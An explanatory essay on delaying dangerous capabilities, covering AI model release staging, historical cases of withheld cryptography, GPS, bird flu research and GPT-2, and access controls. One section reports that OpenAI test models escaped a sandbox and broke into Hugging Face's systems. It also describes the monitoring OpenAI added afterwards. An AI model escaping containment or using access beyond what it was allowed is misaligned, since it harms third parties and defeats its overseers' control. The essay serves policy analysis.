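# Delaying the release of a new technology's most destructive capabilities

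## What does it mean to delay a dangerous capability?

Delaying a dangerous capability means keeping the most destructive uses of a new technology out of general reach for months or years while its developer releases the rest. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first gave the model to a group of large firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems. It had no plans to offer the model to the public.

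A capability is something a technology enables its user to do, and one AI model has many. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose ability to break software came from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code, so nobody could simply remove that ability. It is also dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. A bank's security team and a criminal gang would make much the same requests of the model, at least until it found a flaw. A developer can hold back the whole model or release it with safeguards, which are measures that block or reduce harmful use. Anthropic held back the model while working on safeguards, with the aim of eventually letting its customers use models of the same class safely.

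### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody make it do what its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method of attacking through the flaw, and a patch is the correction that removes it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of both systems have since patched these vulnerabilities.

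Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the research group Epoch AI warns against conflating them in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). A defender can often patch a vulnerability without building an exploit for it, but an attacker has to find the vulnerability and build the exploit. Many of the flaws in the Glasswing announcement were zero-days, meaning the software's developers did not know about them. Developers cannot patch a flaw until they know about it, so much depends on who finds it first.

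Anthropic also withheld the details of flaws that still had no patch. It published a cryptographic hash of them, a short string of characters that reveals nothing in the meantime but will let the company prove later what it knew, and promised to release the specifics once a fix was in place. This is a small example of a delay, in which the people who can fix a flaw learn the details before everyone else.

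### Where a delay can act

An AI model passes through roughly five stages from the laboratory to public availability, and its developer can pause at any of them.

| Stage | Who can use the capability | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Nobody yet | Change the training, or stop it |
| Use inside the company | Employees | Restrict, retrain or shelve the model |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Watch the use, update the model, end access |
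| Public release | Any customer | The same, though some misuse may come first |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing that reaches existing copies |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access more finely, into six levels from fully closed to fully open. Each level has drawbacks, and Solaiman sees the main tension as between containing risk and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. Glasswing belongs in the third row of the table. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes it as a "differential access program".

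Widening access in planned steps is usually called staged release. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes it, a developer can start with a small, chosen group of businesses and widen from there. It can also offer the model over the internet first, from its own computers, and publish the weights only if that trial makes it confident that the danger is minimal. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. While the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can update or withdraw every copy at once. A fault also does less damage if it is discovered while the model has a few users rather than millions.

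Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) that users can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines where nobody is monitoring. The case for waiting is strongest at this last step, because a developer who releases too early through its own service can still limit the damage.

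Delay, as used here, acts on the last three stages. By then the capability already exists and somebody is using it, but who gets it next and when are still undecided.

### Delay, ban and pause

A pause stops development for a time, so nobody gets the new capability, including defenders. A ban aims to keep a capability out of use permanently. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many historical bans and restrictions, which had very mixed results. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held. So have the bans on human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wanted. Decades of prohibition have not stopped people from making or taking recreational drugs.

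Sandberg thinks a ban can work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans in the survey was completely effective. Software is close to the worst case by these criteria, because it is easy to copy and many people want it.

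The pessimism rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is even roughly right, a ban on a cheap and useful capability will only delay it, even if the ban was meant to be permanent. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, since locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that public opposition has plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, without an outright prohibition, by making them too costly to develop. The objection is fair, but it mostly supports making development harder, which is a way of delaying it.

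### What the time is for

A delay is valuable mainly for what people do during it. Most directly, they can fix flaws, as in Glasswing, where partners search their own systems for them. Developers can also build safeguards. Anthropic planned to launch new ones on a less dangerous model and refine them there before relying on them for models like Mythos Preview. Developers can measure the danger too, for instance with uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. A delay also gives people time to agree on rules. Anthropic said it would work with security organisations to recommend how companies should disclose flaws and update software, and had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

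*Delay, Detect, Defend*, a research paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, applies the same reasoning to biology. It estimates that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals will be able to get the information they would need to start a new pandemic single-handedly. It proposes delaying the development and misuse of agents that could cause a pandemic, to give time to build systems that detect threats reliably and prevent nearly all infections.

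### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

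Toner treats the buffer as temporary because any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it. She distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning whatever is most advanced at the moment, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. A government that targets the frontier only has to follow the largest and most expensive systems, while one that targets a fixed capability has to cover more systems every year. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, may limit how many groups can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model needs, but they are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

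Toner illustrates the point with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner argues that AI does develop this way, although nuclear technology did not.

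Toner is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner does not object to those measures in themselves, and welcomes the lag of months or years before open equivalents of frontier models appear. Toner disagrees with them about how long the controls should last and what the controls would have to become if they stayed in place. Toner also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want something like a delay of a year or two.

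The buffer is the time between when the danger becomes clear and when the capability is widely available. Limited restrictions on access lengthen it by delaying wide availability. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by making the danger clear sooner, so that preparation can begin before the capability has fully arrived. Toner thought there was already enough warning to start preparing for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's own tests had put its models "on the cusp" of giving such help.

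The buffer may still be too short. Somebody may discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer at once. Operators of critical infrastructure may also need more time to change their practices than they get. Toner confines the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

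### Differential technology development

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters is older than any of these models. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* argued that people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

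In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) defends the principle on the grounds that timing matters even if every possible technology will eventually be developed. Protective technologies should arrive before the destructive ones they guard against. If that is impossible, the gap should be short, so that other measures, or luck, can prevent disaster until protection arrives. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Easier enrichment might slightly lower the price of nuclear energy, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a nuclear bomb. Bostrom concedes that a little extra time does not solve the problem if protection remains far harder than destruction.

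*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators. It sorts technologies into four categories (most of the examples below are Sandberg's). Risk-increasing technologies, such as fossil fuel power plants, cause gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when engineers fit carbon capture to such a plant. Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing its source. Sandberg gives seat belts as an example, but a vaccine is a clearer one because it doesn't change the virus. Substitute technologies, such as clean energy, provide similar benefits with less risk. In the Mythos case, filters that block dangerous answers would be a safety technology, patches would be a defensive technology, and a less capable model that does most customers' ordinary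 work would be a substitute.

The scheme works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can also change its timing. The 2022 paper presents it as one approach among others, and a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the four categories under a new name. Timing also matters within a single product. Permissive action links, the coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, date from the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed their introduction for years and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety technologies often do little if they come late.

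Foresight is the weaker half of delaying a dangerous capability. Nielsen shows that informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. A country behind a missile shield might feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while other people see geoengineering as a protection against climate change. In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen doubts that many people would now agree.

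A model that finds vulnerabilities is harder still to classify, because the same model can be used for attack and defence. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats advances that help both sides equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them. Staged release extends that exception from countries to customers by giving the maintainers of vulnerable software access to the model before attackers. This helps only if the maintainers finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model from somewhere else.

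## What happened when earlier technologies were held back?

Governments and companies have held back dangerous technologies many times. In the cases below, outsiders reached the same capability within a few months to about 15 years. Some of the governments and companies used that time well, while others hardly used it.

### An attack on ciphers that IBM kept secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM developed, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became a US national standard in 1977. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful, unpublished way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. Two decades later one of the designers, Coppersmith (1994), explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* how the team had dealt with it.

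DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in bits of the secret key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables. A single message is hard to follow through the rounds because the unknown key affects what goes into every table. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. The same key bits enter both, so they cancel out when the attacker compares the two, leaving only the difference. Some differences going into a table produce particular differences coming out far more often than they would by chance. If enough of these likely steps follow one another through the rounds, the attacker can recognise the pattern in the output and work out parts of the key.

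IBM's team chose its tables to make such patterns rare. For any given difference between two inputs, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference, so each table a pattern passes through cuts its probability to a quarter or less. The designers arranged the rest of the cipher so that any pattern would have to pass through many tables. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later worked out an attack on the full cipher, but it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

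IBM published the full cipher but kept the reasons for its design secret. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the team concluded that publishing those reasons would reveal the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken the US lead in cryptography. Outsiders worked out the technique in the late 1980s. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team had to stay silent for 18 years.

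This delay worked about as well as a delay can, since it protected everyone who used DES against an attack they had never heard of. It still had drawbacks. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the government in. Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel that suspicion, so he is hardly neutral, but the enormous effort that Biham and Shamir's attack requires supports his account. The designers of other ciphers could not guard against a technique they did not know about. In 1990 Murphy attacked a newer version of FEAL with twice as many rounds.

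### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages traditionally had to agree on a secret key first, and by the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage all the keys they needed. In an internal paper of January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved that secret messages could in principle be exchanged without a shared secret, provided that the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question occurred to him in bed one night and that the proof took a few minutes.

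Finding a practical method took almost four more years. In November 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send the product to the sender, who would use it to encrypt the message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and finding them from the product is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then found a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line.

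GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the method now called RSA, which is closely related to Cocks's. Outsiders had matched Ellis's idea in six years and Cocks's method in less than three and a half. Williamson did not write up the simplest form of the key exchange until August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same scheme. GCHQ did not reveal that it had made the discoveries first until December 1997, when the methods had been public for two decades.

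GCHQ seems to have done little with its head start in public-key cryptography. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the agency had the mathematics but missed its significance. Armies distribute keys through the chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to write securely to strangers. Businesses do need to, and academics thinking about business uses also invented digital signatures, which no one at GCHQ had thought of. Schneier's evidence is incomplete, because Ellis declined to discuss specific applications and there may have been secret ones. But the first military device known to use the technique came out in the 1980s, well after the academic work.

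### Export controls on encryption

In the United States, the NSA also tried to slow open research on cryptography. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA had hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing such research, but the committee proposed only that authors could voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment.

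The US government had more success with encryption products. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer and might wait months for it. In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. At the time, an ordinary personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key.

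These rules also held back users at home. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and few wanted to build two versions of a product, especially when the stronger version would draw attention to the weakness of the other. Diffie and Landau, critics of the policy, think that by the 1990s the controls served to limit strong encryption inside the United States at least as much as abroad. A law against using it in the United States had no prospect of passing.

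Foreign suppliers quickly filled the gap left by US limits on encryption exports. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed products sold outside the United States and found 805 from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). Software was also hard to contain. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT's publishing house printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it.

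The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It eased the rules for 56-bit products in 1998 and announced in September 1999 that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new regulations came into force in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". Court rulings also pushed the government to relax the controls, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

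Export controls on encryption let intelligence agencies and the police read most of the world's traffic for years longer. Even weak encryption would have hampered them if enough people had used it, because an interception system has a fraction of a second to record or discard each message. The public got nothing comparable from the delay, and some of the damage lasted. In 2015, researchers showed that many web servers still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

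### The degraded GPS signal

The US military released the Global Positioning System (GPS) for civilian use but held back its full precision. From 1990 it added errors to the timing of the civilian satellite signal, a feature called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while military receivers with the right keys could remove the errors. The military wanted ships and aircraft to be able to navigate by GPS without letting an enemy use it to aim missiles.

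Within a few years, users found a way to correct the errors deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. Someone with a receiver at a precisely known position can calculate the current error in each satellite's signal and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers, which are affected by almost the same errors. Surveyors bought commercial versions of this service, called differential GPS. The US Coast Guard built a network of radio beacons that gave ships an accuracy of better than 10 metres, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding. The corrections also removed natural errors, which made the results more accurate than the undegraded signal alone.

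The military itself found the restriction awkward. It did not have enough military receivers for the Gulf War of 1990–91, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and switched the degradation off for months. In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government planned to end the degradation within a decade. On 1 May 2000 he ordered it stopped that night, saying civilian users would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region, which protected it better than a worldwide error that any determined user could correct. The ten-year restriction was useful mainly because it gave the military time to develop this replacement. Meanwhile, civilians had to buy correction equipment, and those who couldn't afford it had to use the less accurate signal.

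### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed around 60% of people with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how human flu spreads. The teams used different methods and reached similar results at almost the same time, so suppressing one paper would not have kept the finding secret.

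In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The journals held the papers back. The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year.

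The board wanted public health officials and qualified scientists to get the missing details privately, but nobody had a system for doing that. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, under conflicting laws on exports and freedom of information. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that it would be better to publish the papers in full after a further delay. Countries with infected poultry could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous strains. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence for the manuscript.

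The delay to publication lasted about six months. In that time the US government introduced a policy for reviewing dangerous research before funding it, and the longer pause in experiments gave several countries time to settle their safety rules. These were real gains for later experiments, but they did not protect anyone from the two already done. The year-long pause also held up research that might have improved surveillance and vaccines, and it did not settle the argument. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and it did not resume until December 2017.

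### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

Security researchers routinely delay publishing dangerous information. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker, and both keep it secret until a patch is available or a deadline passes. The deadline is usually 90 days, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, adopted that limit in 2014.

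Project Zero's rules give the maker 90 days from the report to release a patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details, although it may allow another 14 days when a patch is almost ready. If the patch arrives in time, the team usually waits 30 more days so that users can install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims from learning about it.

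Project Zero added the 14-day grace period in February 2015, after a dispute with Microsoft. The month before, it had published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, and Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk. Project Zero has kept the deadline itself. By the team's own figures, the average time companies took to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. Other pressures on companies grew over the same years, so the deadline may explain only part of the drop.

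*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, sets out a model of how long the protected period should be. It has two decision makers. A public body chooses the deadline *T*, after which it will disclose the flaw, and the software company then chooses the time *p* at which it releases a patch. In simplified form, the company minimises

*C(p) + λL(p, T)*

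where *C(p)* is the cost of producing the patch by time *p*, which is higher for a rushed patch, and *L(p, T)* is the expected loss to users from attacks. The fraction *λ* is less than one, because the company bears only part of its customers' losses. The public body cares about the full cost, *C(p) + L(p, T)*.

The company keeps working on its patch until the money it saves by waiting another day equals its own share of the harm that day causes. Society would want it to stop sooner, when the saving equals all of the harm, so a company left alone patches too late. A shorter deadline for disclosing the flaw corrects this, because attacks increase once the flaw is public and each day without a patch then does the company more harm. But with no protected period, users would be exposed before anyone could have written a patch. The best deadline therefore gives the company some time, but less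 than it would like. In some cases the company responds by releasing its patch on the day of the deadline.

In one extension of the model, a longer period does not always produce a better patch. In another, some users can protect themselves in other ways, such as by switching off the affected feature. The public body can then disclose earlier, although users who cannot protect themselves may end up worse off. The right period depends on how fast a good patch can be made and how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves, so the model does not yield 90 days or any other universal number.

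Estimates of how often outsiders rediscover a secret software flaw vary a lot. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of such flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of them in a year. That same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws mainly in browsers and phones and put the figure at 15–20%. Some of the difference is probably because many researchers search the same popular programs.

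Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that giving selected defenders early access to an AI model has the same structure as the 90-day rule for disclosing software flaws. The defenders' repairs correspond to the company's patch, and an attacker getting a comparable model corresponds to someone else independently finding the flaw. The 90-day rule works by making the company expect publication, so early access can put the same pressure on defenders only if the developer announces a release date.

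### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs of prose. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text, and released a much smaller one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experience, explains that the company left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The sizes below are in parameters, another name for weights.

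| 2019 | Largest version released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' writing and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models with other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A better detector |

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the full GPT-2 model in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped select the samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied its biases and ways to detect its output.

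These studies informed OpenAI's last decision, which was to release the full model. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 of the version already available. This small difference made the company more willing to publish it. The Middlebury team had shown that it could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also watched for misuse and found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had gone beyond discussion. The weakest result was in detection. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

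Other groups had caught up long before November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several groups also held back their largest models, so for six months the delay worked partly because others cooperated. That ended in August, when two master's students at Brown University with no language-model experience trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and put it online. It performed about as well as the original on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that the training took about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect the output of other large models.

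OpenAI kept to its schedule even after larger models had appeared elsewhere. There was little left to protect by then, but it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022, first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, as Solaiman records.

OpenAI lost some credibility by delaying the release of GPT-2. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual process was welcome but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2025, when its *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a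 system's apparent power. It attributes this caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, for which developers could only practise. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier wording that called the caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, who took part in the decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejects this history. He says that nobody based the decision on an expected leap and that many security experts were grateful for the caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He is more worried that the new account sets a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

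Brundage's argument that the decision was reasonable is the stronger one. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use such a model, and nine months was a short time to wait to find out. But the forecast of harm was wrong for a model this weak. In an essay discussed in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, draws the lesson that people can be right about what will happen and still misjudge when it will happen and how severe it will be. Willison (2026) notes that replication has since become about 600 times cheaper, and that by January 2026 about $73 was enough to train a model that outscored GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

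### Comparing the cases

| What was held back | By whom | How long until others had it | Main use of the time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 14–16 years | Strengthening DES | Suspicion of a trap door; weaker ciphers elsewhere |
| Public-key methods | GCHQ | 3–6 years | None known | Missed applications |
| Strong encryption products | US government | Foreign products on sale throughout the 1990s | Continued interception | Weak security at home; lost sales |
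| Precise civilian GPS | US military | A few years, through corrections | Developing regional denial | Correction equipment; poorer navigation |
| H5N1 methods and mutations | Journals, on US advice | Two teams had them from the start | Rules for later research | A year's lost research |
| Details of a software flaw | Finder and software maker | Estimates of 6–20% rediscovered within a year | Writing and installing a patch | Users unaware of the flaw |
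| Full GPT-2 | OpenAI | About 6 months | Studies of misuse and detection | Accusations of hype |

The delays did most good where the holder had something specific to repair. IBM could change the tables in its cipher, and a software company can write a patch. GCHQ had nothing to repair, and its several years of exclusive knowledge brought no known benefit. OpenAI's partners learned a fair amount about GPT-2, but no patch could protect the public from convincing text, and the detectors were not good enough to protect them either.

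The length of the lead depended largely on how many other people were working on the problem. IBM's lead lasted longest because hardly anyone outside governments studied ciphers in 1974. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 was short because it had published its general method, and anyone with enough computing power could follow it. Neither IBM nor OpenAI controlled the length of the delay, whatever date it had in mind.

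Most of the restrictions also outlived their usefulness. GCHQ stayed silent for 20 years after others had published its methods. Diffie and Landau point out that the law on military exports applied regardless of whether a ban would stop a buyer from getting the product elsewhere. The 90-day rule avoids this problem because it ends unless somebody makes a case for extending it. The flu researchers also set an end date, but it slipped from 60 days to a year.

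These cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is, because they are all secrets that came out. An intelligence agency may still hold methods that nobody else has found, and those would be missing from the table.

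## How can a company restrict who gets a dangerous capability, and when?

IBM and GCHQ could keep their methods secret or publish them, with little choice in between. An AI company has more options because customers usually access its model on computers the company controls. It can choose who gets access, give customers different versions of the same model, monitor how they use it, and revoke their access.

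### Use inside the company

The strictest arrangement, short of shelving a model, is to let only employees use it. The company can log every request, retrain the model or switch it off, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview this way on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff first spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour to make sure it would not damage the company's systems. This was Anthropic's first such review.

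A model can do damage outside the company even when only employees have access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running risky software, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the testing procedure left out the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products. Any such test carries some of this risk, because a company cannot measure a model's most dangerous capabilities while blocking the model from using them.

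After the break-in, OpenAI widened its monitoring, which had covered only the internal work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

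A model's weights can be stolen however much access the company allows, since they have to be stored somewhere. A thief who copies them escapes all of the company's controls. When OpenAI tightened its internal security in August, it included stronger protection and encryption for the weights.

### Named partners

A company can also open a model to organisations it has picked. Glasswing partners accepted terms that limited their use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose them largely by how much harm an attack on their software would do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic required each of these partners to meet its security standards before getting access.

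Every partner has staff, contractors and suppliers who may let somebody else in. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model. They used it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had reportedly guessed the model's online location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

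The intruders do not seem to have done any harm, but Anthropic deserves little credit for that, because they had been using the model for two weeks when the story came out. A company can revoke access in seconds, but only after it notices that someone unauthorized has it.

Picking partners by hand is also slow. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and no company can choose that many one at a time.

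### Vetted users

Under vetted access, users apply for the capability instead of being invited to use it. In Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they want to do, how risky it is, and how much they could contribute to security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

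OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the other controls, including identity checks, monitoring and signed legal statements. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in, so a stolen password is not enough to take over an account.

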